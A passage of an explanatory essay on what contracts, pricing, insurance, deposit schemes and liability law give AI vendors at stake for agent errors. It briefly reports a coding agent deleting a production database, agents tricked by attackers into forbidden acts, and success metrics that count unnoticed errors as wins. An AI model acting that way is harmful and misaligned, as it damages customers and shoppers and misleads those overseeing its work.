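When a customer notices errors and leaves, the model provider may lose too little to justify improving the model. Suppose a retailer pays its application vendor $1 for each of 52,000 decisions a year, and 20 cents of each dollar goes to the model provider, half of it profit. The provider then makes $5,200 a year from this retailer. At a 10% discount rate, losing that profit permanently has a present value of $52,000, so a model improvement that costs more is not worth making for this retailer alone.

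A large customer has more weight with a provider than a small one, but may not get much more attention. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company spends $10 million a year with a provider whose yearly revenue is $20 billion. A profit-maximising provider should in principle care about losing $10 million, whatever its own size, but a 0.05% fall in revenue is too small to stand out from the ordinary variation in sales, and nobody may ask why it happened. A small application vendor that gets a fifth of its revenue from the same customer will certainly want to know why it lost the account.

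In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". The firing argument relies on exit, but a cancelled subscription does not show the vendor whether the customer disliked the errors, the price or the invoices. A complaint takes more of the customer's time, but an engineer can learn from it which receipt the agent misread and which rule it applied. A vendor also takes a complaint more seriously if the customer could leave.

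Leaving and complaining can also work against each other. Hirschman observed that the customers who care most about quality, and whose complaints would have been most useful, are often the first to leave. The retailers who stay with an AI vendor may be those who never check its agent's work.

Hirschman also pointed out that unhappy customers may just trade places. Suppose three vendors sell refund agents with the same 3% error rate, and each year 10% of each vendor's customers leave over the errors and switch to one of the other two. Each departure punishes a vendor, but every vendor gains as many customers as it loses, so none loses money. The condition therefore depends on the net loss of customers, which can be close to zero when all the vendors make similar mistakes, even if customers switch all the time.

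### Errors that nobody measures

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström, who developed the model of career concerns, and Paul Milgrom studied a related problem, in which an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, a stronger reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. Paying teachers by test results, for example, may improve those results but reduce the effort teachers put into what the tests leave out. An employer in this position may do better to pay a fixed salary.

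The retailer notices the refund agent's 10 wrongful payments each week much more than its 10 wrongful refusals, so the vendor can please the retailer by making the agent more suspicious. If wrongful payments fall from 10 to 4 and wrongful refusals rise from 10 to 20, the agent makes 24 errors a week instead of 20, but the retailer loses 60% less money. A stronger threat to leave gives the vendor more reason to make this change. Similarly, customers who choose a model by its average benchmark score encourage vendors to raise that score, even if the model gets no better at warning people when it is unsure.

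How serious this is depends on whether the tasks compete. For example, an agent that misreads dates will wrongly pay some refunds and wrongly refuse others. A vendor that fixes the date problem to save the retailer money also helps shoppers, even though nobody was measuring the errors that hurt them.

### A provider and the firms that build on its model

Klein and Leffler treat the seller as one firm, but a refund agent usually comes from two firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The language model lowers the agencies' operating costs, but it sometimes causes accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency is then fined or loses goodwill.

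Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training.
2. It bargains with each firm separately over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to do for itself.
4. The firms choose how much to sell.

More safety data reduces accidents, with diminishing returns. The provider's data is less suited to each firm's work than the firm's own data, but it benefits all the firms at once.

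Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than is best for the industry's total profit. An agency with lower accident costs can afford to sell more, and some of the extra business comes from other agencies. The agency counts this as a gain, while for the industry it is only a transfer. In Tsoy's formulas, a firm's incentive to reduce its accident costs exceeds the industry's by a factor of

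(2 + *γ*(*N* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

where *N* is the number of firms and *γ* measures, from 0 to 1, how interchangeable their products are. With five firms and *γ* = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If doubling the safety data halves the accident costs, and the firms do some training of their own, each ends up with about 1.5 times as much safety data as would maximise their joint profit.

That is not necessarily too much. Tsoy also calculates what spending would be best for "market welfare", which adds the benefit that consumers get from their purchases. By that measure, the five firms in the example spend slightly too little, and would spend too much only if they had more rivals or closer substitutes. Market welfare still leaves out any direct harm from accidents that the firms do not pay for, such as the loss to the shopper whose refund was wrongly refused.

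The provider may spend too little because it gets only part of the benefit. Suppose extra safety training would cost the provider $3 million and be worth $1 million to each of five agencies. The training is worthwhile, since the agencies would gain $5 million. The provider has to pay for it before negotiating fees, however. If it bargains about as well as the agencies do, it recovers half of the gain, or $2.5 million, so it does not do the training. Each agency would be willing to contribute $700,000, but negotiating fees with one agency at a time does not secure these contributions.

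In Tsoy's model, the provider does not always underinvest in safety, because competition makes safety worth more to each firm and so raises the price the provider can charge for it. Underinvestment by the provider also does not always make the final product less safe. As long as the firms do some safety training themselves, they make up for the shortfall, though at greater cost. An application vendor may be able to do this, but a retailer that can only rewrite the agent's instructions has much less scope to do so.

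In the basic model, the provider pays nothing for accidents and has no reputation to lose, so it cares about safety only because safer AI models earn higher fees. Tsoy finds that if the law moved some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, only the fees would change. If the provider has to pay $100,000 a year that an agency used to pay, it charges the agency $100,000 more. An accident still costs the two of them the same in total, so they have the same reason to prevent it as before.

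Liability beyond what the firms already owe does affect safety, but in two opposite ways. It makes each accident more expensive, which encourages prevention. It also makes the business less profitable, so the provider and the firms have less reason to invest in it. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

Tsoy also sketches a market with several providers, in which firms that can switch providers pay lower fees but spending on safety stays the same. This result weighs against the firing argument, because the threat to leave does not lead to a safer model. It does not refute the argument, though, which depends on providers being able to attract customers by offering a safer model. The sketch rules that out by matching firms with providers before anyone has spent money on safety.

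The results also depend on other assumptions. The firms are all alike, and the language model gives none of them a large enough advantage to drive out the others. Accidents become less common smoothly and predictably as safety data grows, and safety training never makes the model less useful. Every accident costs the firm money, and its losses are proportional to how often accidents happen, so the problem of unnoticed errors does not arise. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lower-impact errors. Wrong refunds fit that description well, but the loss of a company's entire production database fits it less well, at least from the company's point of view.

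### Rules that let the provider relax

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches a less reassuring conclusion about the same supply chain. Its basic model has one provider and one specialist firm that adapts the provider's AI model for a particular use. The two firms first agree how to divide the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The provider then does its safety work, and the specialist adds to it.

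In a simple case of the model, the cost and revenue parameters all equal 1 and the two firms split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the provider brings the product to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a regulator required the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4, the product's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The provider could count on the specialist to reach the minimum without help, so it would stop spending on safety, and the specialist would do no more than the rule required.

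| Rule | Final safety level | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist must reach 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row shows that stricter rules for both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer. The firms could not have achieved this through a promise, because the specialist moves last and would gain by doing less than it agreed to. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

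Going by the second row, holding only the company nearest the customer responsible, as the downstream principle does, could reduce the pressure on the provider, which is the only firm that can retrain the underlying model. Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost function and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing the safety work, so it can charge for whatever that work saves the firms. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the provider gets the same share of revenue no matter who made the product safe. Neither model closely fits a retailer that pays a listed price per request.

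### New names and new model versions

Klein and Leffler assume that a disgraced firm cannot return under another name. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, study what happens when it can. They mainly have in mind autonomous agents that sell services over blockchains, where creating a new identity is easy. In each period, an agent either serves its customers honestly for a fee or takes what they have entrusted to it and starts again with a poor reputation.

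A better reputation brings in more business, which increases both the agent's future fees and the amount it could steal. Suppose the agent earns 6 cents on every dollar it handles and could steal 70 cents of it. If the agent values next period's income at 95% of this period's, the fees from handling one more dollar in every period are worth $1.20, which is more than the 70 cents it could steal, so a better reputation makes the agent more honest. If it values next period's income at 90%, the fees are worth only 60 cents, and a better reputation makes theft more tempting. This comparison holds when reputation changes slowly.

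Gatta and colleagues also compare two punishments. One makes the agent start again as a newcomer with no track record. The other lowers its rating but lets it keep its identity and long history. Misconduct is generally more attractive under the second punishment, because more of the agent's reputation survives. Forcing an offender to take a new identity can therefore discipline it better than letting it keep the old one.

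A vendor that releases a new model version under an established brand is like the agent that keeps its identity, and may be even better off. The brand keeps its long history, while complaints about the previous version lose much of their force. If the retailer has just finished checking 3,800 decisions, its results describe a model the vendor may no longer sell.

The comparison has limits. The company behind the brand keeps the same contracts and assets, and a well-known provider cannot quietly take on a new identity, though a small application vendor might. The new version may also be better, in which case customers are right to disregard the old complaints. And Gatta and colleagues model deliberate theft, so their argument applies to a vendor that knowingly skimps, not to one that makes honest mistakes.

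Frequent new versions could even strengthen a vendor's incentive to perform well. Career concerns fade as a record grows, but a new model gives customers a reason to reassess the vendor, so it cannot rely on an old reputation for long. This works only if customers can learn how good the model is before the next one replaces it. They would notice if the error rate jumped to 20%, but probably not if it rose from 2% to 3%.

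### Why a vendor's incentive can be stronger than a clerk's

Even if its customers rarely notice errors and seldom leave, the vendor in the first table would turn down a saving of up to $4 million a year. The clerk in the no-shirking example would take care only if it cost at most $2,000 a year. The vendor's spending also prevents more errors, because one improvement reaches every copy of the agent. Suppose the vendor serves 1,000 retailers of the same size, for which the agent makes a total of 52 million decisions a year. Lowering the error rate from 2% to 1.9% would prevent 52,000 errors a year, while the same improvement in one clerk who handles 52,000 requests would prevent 52. A vendor can therefore afford tests that no single retailer would pay for, although a faulty update also reaches every copy.

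Economists disagree about whether size makes a firm more trustworthy. Eric Rasmusen and Edward Iacobucci, whose work Klerman discusses, argue that a large firm has more to lose from skimping but also saves more by it, and that the two effects cancel out. Klerman replies that a large firm is more likely to get caught. If each customer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the firm, the chance that at least one does so is just under 10% with 100 customers and over 99% with 5,000.

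The objection is also weaker for software, because testing a model costs about the same whether 100 or 5,000 companies use it. A vendor that skimps on testing therefore saves no more as it grows, but it puts more profit at risk. The objection is stronger when the vendor saves on each request, as when it quietly switches to a cheaper model.

A large group of customers could also solve the sample-size problem by pooling their records. If 77 retailers each checked 50 decisions from the same agent in one month, they would have 3,850 decisions, enough for one of the two samples needed to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 3% one. But retailers seldom pool such records. The vendor may receive complaints from all of them, and would then know the most about its agent's errors, but it also has the most reason to keep quiet about them. Pooling is unnecessary for a glaring failure, because a single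 customer can make it public.

*Quality-Ensuring Profits*, which extends Klein and Leffler's reasoning, argues that not every customer has to check quality. A few discerning customers can be enough, because the firm does not want to lose their business. A small retailer may therefore benefit when a large bank tests the same model thoroughly. The retailer benefits less if the vendor can tell which customers are checking and give them better service. It also benefits only if its problems are similar to the bank's. A bank has little reason to test, for example, whether an agent can read the date on a shoe shop's receipt.

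## What contracts, pricing and insurance put at stake for vendors

Klein and Leffler's model leaves out enforceable contracts. A contract that made the vendor pay for wrong refunds would give it a reason to prevent them even if no customer left. But a customer can enforce only the promises a vendor has made, and AI vendors promise almost nothing in their standard terms about whether an agent's answers and actions will be right.

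### What vendors promise in their standard terms

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and recorded how each vendor dealt with ownership, liability, data and automated use. The vendors typically give users the rights to whatever the tool produces and make them responsible for checking that it is correct and legal. Replit, for example, accepts no liability for the accuracy of content on its service.

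Some vendors also demand an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover specified losses or legal claims against the vendor. Cursor, whose coding agent PocketOS was using when it lost its database, requires users to cover claims arising from unauthorised use, broken laws or content they submit. JetBrains requires users to cover claims about their inputs and outputs, so a customer could owe the vendor money over something the AI wrote.

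Treude points out that these terms treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of what the user intended, however much the agent did by itself. That was reasonable when a tool suggested a line of code and a programmer decided whether to keep it, but it is harder to defend when an agent runs a long series of commands before anyone checks them.

Consumers get no firmer promises. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms for EU consumers of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat in November 2025. Two annotators answered the same 59 questions about each service, and an adjudicator helped them settle 86 discrepancies. None of the six companies gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability, even to paying customers. All six could change the service without notice and made the user liable for the outputs.

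Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include a warning that "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended". They also cap Anthropic's liability to a consumer, where the law allows, at $100 or the fees paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120.

Uniform terms weaken the threat to leave, because a customer who wants an accuracy guarantee cannot get one by switching among these six services. Edwards and colleagues, whom Pandit and colleagues cite, examined 13 providers' terms. They thought a "de facto cartel" of powerful companies was more likely to keep imposing clauses that suited them than competition was to eventually make the terms fairer.

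Mack's article *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, from Stanford's CodeX centre, compares AI vendors' business contracts with ordinary contracts for online software. It uses figures from TermScout, a company that rates how fair contracts are.

| Clause | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
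| Warrants that the product will match its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not disclose how many AI contracts were in the sample or how TermScout chose them. If there were 100 AI contracts, a gap as large as the one between 88% and 81% would arise by chance about one time in ten. A gap as large as the one between 17% and 42% would arise by chance less than one time in 100, even with only 30 AI contracts. Biased selection could still explain the larger gap, for instance if the AI vendors in the sample were mostly young companies.

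The figures suggest that AI vendors have kept the software industry's habit of capping liability, while many have dropped the warranty that a product will match its documentation. But that warranty would not help much with wrong refunds. If the documentation warns that the agent can make mistakes, an agent that makes mistakes still matches the documentation.

### What model providers cover for businesses

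A business that buys directly from a large model provider does get one valuable promise about copyright. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, if someone sues a paying customer claiming that Claude's output infringes their intellectual property, Anthropic takes over the defence and pays what the court awards. The liability cap does not apply to this indemnity, but some claims are excluded, such as those that arise from the customer's own inputs or from combining the output with another company's technology.

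Anthropic treats wrong answers very differently. It disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate or error-free, and leaves the customer to decide when a person should review them. For anything outside the indemnity, it owes at most the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It owes nothing for lost profits, goodwill or data, and the data exclusion would matter a great deal to a company in PocketOS's position.

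OpenAI divides responsibility in much the same way. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, it covers intellectual property claims over output for its API and enterprise customers, unless they ignored or switched off its safety features. But users of its agents are responsible for supervising them and for the actions the agents take on their behalf, including any purchases.

OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 capped liability at 12 months' fees, with exceptions including gross negligence and wilful misconduct. In it, OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation, then immediately stated that it did not guarantee accurate content. A newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The site's summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, which a language model wrote and no person checked,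 describes the same 12-month limit.

Google Cloud also promises to cover customers against intellectual property claims over the output of its generative AI products, and according to ConductAtlas, it caps its liability at 12 months' fees. In an overview published about two years after ChatGPT's launch, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all offered intellectual property indemnities, and that vendors often disclaimed any warranty that output is accurate. IAPP also reported that more expensive enterprise plans came with higher liability caps, and that only the largest customers could negotiate their own terms.

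The retailer in the refund example would usually sign with an application vendor instead, and might get less protection. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, does not guarantee that output is accurate or cover copyright claims over it. In Mack's sample, only 33% of the AI contracts included an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

Vendors of online services often promise credits when the service is unavailable for too long, but these credits don't cover errors. If an agent promptly answers all 1,000 refund requests in a week and gets 20 wrong, the vendor owes no credit because the service was always available.

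The copyright indemnities offer some support for the firing argument. IAPP's overview presents them as a response to customers' worries about infringement, so providers will apparently take on a risk if enough customers care about it. But copyright was probably an easier risk to accept than wrong answers. The risk of infringement comes largely from the provider's own choice of training data, and lawsuits over a single customer's output are rare. Wrong answers are common, and the harm they do depends on how the customer uses them.

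According to Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products, but sophisticated customers increasingly seek measurable accuracy standards and remedies for poor work. Morgan Lewis, which advises both customers and vendors, recommends that the vendor answer for how it produced the work and the customer for how it used it. Under this division, a vendor would be at fault for writing insecure code with AI, but the customer would bear the risk if it modified the code and deployed it without retesting.

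This division suits a report or software that the vendor hands over. It is harder to apply to a refund agent, which reads the receipt and pays within seconds. The vendor can say the retailer chose to let the agent pay without review, and the retailer can say the vendor sold the agent for exactly that purpose. They would have to agree in advance which payments need a person's approval.

### A $500,000 loss under a $60,000 cap

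Suppose a company pays $60,000 a year for an agent, and the agent makes a mistake that costs the company $500,000. Of this, $300,000 is money that the agent paid out wrongly and $200,000 is profit that the company lost while it sorted out the problem. If a court or arbitrator enforces terms like Anthropic's as written, the company's claim shrinks in three steps:

1. The company has to show that the vendor broke a promise or was otherwise at fault. Since the vendor never promised that the agent would act correctly, the claim may end here and the company recovers nothing.
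2. If the claim survives, the exclusion of lost profits removes $200,000 and leaves $300,000.
3. The cap reduces the $300,000 to $60,000.

At best, the vendor pays 12% of the loss and the company bears the other $440,000. If the company had been a customer for only three months, the cap would be $15,000, or 3% of the loss. So the cap is lowest when the company has had the least time to learn how the agent fails.

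The cap also affects which precautions are worth paying for. Suppose a loss like this has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the vendor could prevent it by paying $2,000 a year per customer for a person to check unusual payments. The check would save the customer $5,000 a year on average, but would save the vendor at most $600 a year in compensation. A customer that has just lost $500,000 will probably also leave. If the vendor makes a profit of $12,000 a year on the account, losing it permanently costs $120,000 in today's money at a 10% discount rate, which adds $1,200 a year to the vendor's expected saving. The total is then at most $1,800 a year, which is less than the check costs.

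This result is close. If the disaster drove away one more customer of the same size, the check would be worth $3,000 a year to the vendor. When a failure becomes public, the bad publicity can therefore matter more to the vendor than the contract.

The cap hardly matters for everyday errors. If the refund agent's ten wrongful payments a week average $60 each, they cost the retailer $31,200 a year. The retailer pays its vendor $52,000 a year, so the vendor could compensate it in full without reaching the cap. But the retailer would struggle to recover the money because the vendor never promised correct decisions. The shoppers whose refunds the agent wrongly refused have no contract with the vendor.

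An employer could not recover $500,000 from a clerk either, so compensation was never much of a reason to trust clerks. A large vendor could afford to pay that much, so full liability would be a better reason to trust it than the threat of losing an account, but the liability cap rules that out.

There is still a reasonable case for capping vendors' liability. A vendor that had to pay $500,000 each to 1% of its customers every year would need to charge every customer about $5,000 more a year. Unless the vendor could price each customer's risk separately, a shop whose agent can only approve $20 refunds would help pay for losses at companies that give agents access to their production databases. Customers who expected full compensation would also have less reason to restrict what their agents can do. Only customers can take some precautions, such as keeping powerful access tokens out of files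 an agent can read.

Contracts can also weaken the threat to leave. Anthropic's business customers can end their agreement at any time. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, however, a customer that had committed to a minimum spend could not cancel that commitment, and if it left without cause, the unpaid balance was due immediately. A company that committed to $60,000 and left without cause after paying $20,000 would still owe $40,000, so OpenAI would lose nothing until the contract came up for renewal.

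Anthropic's terms also require arbitration of disputes and bar class actions. If 1,000 retailers each lost $31,200 a year to the same fault, each would have to bring its own claim, and most would probably decide a claim wasn't worth the legal fees.

### Charging for results

Pricing can give a vendor a stake in avoiding errors without any lawsuit, but the usual pricing for language models does not. In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026) observe that providers on the platforms that connect them with users typically charge a fixed price per token (a short piece of text). The provider therefore earns the same for a wrong answer as for a right one of the same length. If the customer notices the error and runs the request again, the provider is paid for both attempts.

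Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays for each task that the agent completes successfully. Intercom and Sierra have both sold customer service agents this way. Suppose the refund vendor charges $1 for each correct decision and nothing for a wrong one. If it serves 1,000 retailers of the same size, cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% would produce 520,000 more correct decisions a year and bring in another $520,000. A vendor that charged $1 for every decision, right or wrong, would gain nothing directly from the improvement.

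The incentive is still small compared with the harm. A wrongful $60 refund costs the retailer $60 but the vendor only its $1 fee. If the vendor had to repay every wrongful refund in full, it would return $31,200 of the $52,000 it charges each retailer, and it would have to raise its price considerably or turn the business away.

The incentive also depends on who decides what counts as a success. The cheapest method is for the vendor's software to count a request as resolved if the shopper doesn't come back. All 20 of the week's errors could then count as successes, because the ten shoppers the agent wrongly paid have no reason to complain, and some or all of the ten it wrongly turned away may give up.

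Letting the retailer decide creates the opposite problem, because the retailer could save money by rejecting good work, much as the employer in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model could keep a worker's deposit by making a false accusation. It would be fairer for someone independent to check a random sample and scale up the penalty. If the checker examined 50 of the roughly 4,300 decisions made each month, a penalty of about $5,200 for each wrongful $60 payment in the sample would, on average, make the vendor bear the full cost. But the sample would contain only about one such payment every two months, so the vendor's income would depend heavily on luck.

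Paying only for completed tasks can even make an agent less careful, because it discourages the agent's designers from letting it ask for help. Suppose the vendor receives a fee *f* if the agent decides a request correctly, pays a penalty *L* if it decides wrongly, and gets nothing if the agent passes the request to a person. If *p* is the chance that the agent is right, the vendor does better when the agent decides the request itself if

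*p* > *L* / (*f* + *L*)

With a $1 fee and no penalty for errors, the vendor earns most from an agent that never asks for help, even when it is only guessing. With a $60 penalty, the agent should decide without help only if it is at least 98.4% likely to be right. It must also be well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

The existence of outcome-based pricing does not show that it reduces errors. To test whether it does, a researcher would have to compare similar customers on different pricing plans and count errors independently of the vendor, because the vendor's own success rate would count unnoticed errors as successes.

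Rontogiannis and colleagues propose another way to reward quality, in which a platform chooses between providers for the customer. The customer sets a minimum average score, and each provider bids a price for handling a request. The platform grades the responses and sends most requests to the cheapest provider that appears to meet the minimum. It pays that provider roughly what the next cheapest qualified provider would have charged, so a provider has no reason to exaggerate its costs. A provider gets paid even for a wrong response, but the platform selects for quality by no longer sending requests to providers whose average falls too low.

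The platform drops a provider only when the provider's average score plus a margin of uncertainty is below the minimum. After *m* graded responses, with *N* providers, the margin is

√[ ln(2π²*Nm*² / 3*δ*) / 2*m* ]

where *δ* is the accepted chance of ever wrongly dropping a provider that is good enough. With three providers and a *δ* of 5%, it would take about 149,000 graded decisions to drop a provider that is right 97% of the time when the retailer requires 98%. That is nearly three years of the retailer's requests. The margin is deliberately cautious, since it has to hold for any pattern of scores and at every moment, and a less cautious rule would need fewer decisions.

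The method also requires the platform to grade each response. Rontogiannis and colleagues tested it on mathematics and general question-answering benchmarks, which come with known answers. The cheapest provider's profit margin under the scheme ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required. The researchers take this as a sign that fixed prices are inefficient. The experiments did not test whether the scheme leads providers to make their models more accurate.

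### Insurance against AI errors

Depending on the policy, the company's insurer might cover the $440,000 of the $500,000 loss that the vendor does not. Some insurers have begun to exclude losses caused by AI from general business policies, while others sell cover specifically for AI failures.

Insurance compensates the customer, but does not by itself make the vendor more careful. If the insurer pays for the damage, the customer may complain less. Insurance encourages vendors to be careful only if the premium depends on how reliable the agent is. With a 1% yearly chance of a $500,000 loss, a policy that just covered its expected payouts would cost $5,000 a year. If the insurer knew that another vendor's agent was half as risky, it could charge users of that agent $2,500. A customer would be willing to pay the safer vendor up to $2,500 a year more, which would give vendors a reason to make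 their agents safer.

An insurer can find out which agents are safer more easily than a single retailer can, because it receives claims from many customers. It could also require testing before offering cover. But it mostly hears about large losses, because a retailer won't file a claim over a $60 refund and most policies leave small losses with the customer. Insurers also need past claims to set their prices, and each new model version makes the old claims less informative.

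It would make less difference if the vendor were the one insured. When a contract caps the vendor's liability at $60,000, the expected payout on the same 1% risk is at most $600 a year, so halving the risk would save the vendor no more than $300 a year. Mack suggests that vendors could offer warranties backed by insurance, which would give insurers a larger risk to price, but reports no data on whether such warranties would reduce errors.

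### Deposits behind specific promises

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose that vendors put down money in advance and lose some of it whenever an agent breaks a specific rule. They have built a working prototype, but no vendor's customers depend on it yet. It works as follows:

1. The vendor writes a promise as a rule that a computer can check, such as "the agent will not pay more than $200 without a supervisor's approval". It sets a payout for each violation and deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds according to fixed rules.
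2. As the agent works, recording software logs its actions and any approvals. It regularly sends the customer a signed digital fingerprint of the log, and puts some fingerprints on the blockchain, so that later changes to the log are detectable.
3. A customer who spots a violation files a claim and puts down a smaller sum as a bond.
4. An independent verifier checks the log against the rule. If the agent broke the rule, the customer receives the payout and gets the bond back. If not, the vendor keeps the bond. A vendor that fails to produce a matching log within three days loses automatically.

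Despite its name, this arrangement has little in common with ordinary insurance, because no insurer spreads the loss among many customers. It is closer to the deposit that Shapiro and Stiglitz considered for workers, except that the verifier and the customer's bond are supposed to prevent false accusations.

The rules have to be objective. A program can check whether a refund exceeded $200 or had a supervisor's approval, but it can't easily check whether the agent was right to believe a shopper who said that a coat had arrived torn. Any promise the vendor could make would therefore not cover many of the refund agent's errors, although the scheme might work well for actions like deleting a database without permission.

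Hua and colleagues tested the system on records from three sets of simulated tasks. It detected at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% after they changed the software around the agent to record approvals and similar information in a structured form. It raised false alarms in about 7% of the runs without violations.

The overall figures overstate how well the system works for a use like refunds. Most of the violations came from a security test in which an attacker tries to trick the agent into a specific forbidden act, and the system caught over 90% of those. In the airline and retail customer service tasks, which are much closer to refund work, it caught 49 of 274 runs with violations, or 18%. With better records, it caught 164, or 60%. Three language models labeled these runs, and their majority verdict matched that of human annotators in 27 of 30 cases.

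The customer still has to notice the violation before filing a claim. If the retailer notices one wrongful refund in five and the system confirms 60% of those, a $60 payout costs the vendor an average of $7.20 per wrongful refund. The table compares this with the other arrangements, also for a $60 wrongful refund.

| Arrangement | Vendor's average loss per wrongful refund |
|---|---|
| Payment per token | Nothing |
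| $1 per success, and silence counts as success | Nothing |
| $1 per success, and the retailer notices one error in five | $0.20 |
| Deposit with a $60 payout | $7.20 |
| Full compensation for every error | $60 |

A payout of $500 would raise the vendor's average loss to the full $60. It would also give customers more reason to trick the agent into breaking a rule and then claim the money. Hua and colleagues accept this risk because they think an agent should keep to its rules even when someone tries to manipulate it. A vendor might be less willing to accept it with its own deposit at stake.

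Running the system costs under one cent per session in blockchain fees and takes less than a tenth of a second per action. Hua and colleagues measured the fees, the time and how many violations the system caught. They did not test whether vendors with a deposit at stake build agents that make fewer errors, and they leave open how large the payouts and deposits should be.

They also describe how a vendor that knows how to make its own agent break a rule could do so in its own sessions, claim the payouts, and empty the deposit before real customers file their claims. Everyone could see that the deposit was gone, so the trick would work only once and the vendor would lose its reputation. Protection against a dishonest vendor therefore still depends partly on customers being willing to leave.

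## Court rulings and liability laws

Contracts and deposits protect the customers who sign up to them, but not the shoppers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses, or most other outsiders an agent can harm. What these people can recover depends on the general law of liability for harm.

### What an employer owes for an employee's mistake

In most legal systems, an employer has to compensate outsiders for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If a clerk carelessly damages a shopper's coat while inspecting a return, the shopper can claim compensation from the retailer, but gains nothing if the retailer fires the clerk. The employer can sometimes try to recover the money from the employee, but it rarely does, since few employees could pay.

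Vicarious liability gives an employer a reason to hire, train and supervise its staff carefully, and firing is one of the employer's tools. So a shopper can deal with a clerk without knowing whether the clerk fears being fired. But an employer is usually not vicariously liable for an independent contractor, such as an outside firm that paints the shop. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a contractor, because the law does not treat it as a person who can commit a wrong. Courts therefore have to decide whether the company that uses an agent is liable for the agent's errors, and whether the company that made the agent is also liable.

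### Air Canada and its chatbot

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, and Air Canada refused to pay.

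Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also free the airline from liability for what its human staff tell customers. The tribunal interpreted the argument as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

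The exact holding was negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, it gave misleading information without taking reasonable care over its accuracy, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees. (It added up the two fares wrongly, so the award was C$10 too low.)

The ruling is well known but has limited authority, because it comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts. Hedley (2024) thought its analysis rather superficial in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list for lawyers. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the decision does not settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

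The ruling also leaves open how careful a company has to be. The tribunal found a lack of reasonable care without discussing how often the chatbot was wrong or how Air Canada had tested it. If other courts reason the same way, a company that deploys an agent will pay for many errors however thoroughly it tested the agent. If they require evidence of carelessness, a retailer whose agent gets only 2 refunds in 100 wrong may have a good defence against a negligence claim. The retailer would still owe any refund its own sales terms promised.

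The case is even weaker evidence about AI vendors. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada did not explain how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. No vendor was a party to the case. Air Canada may have had a claim against whoever supplied the chatbot, depending on their contract.

### Workday and the employer's agent

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether people who are not a vendor's customers can hold it directly liable. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived at about one in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

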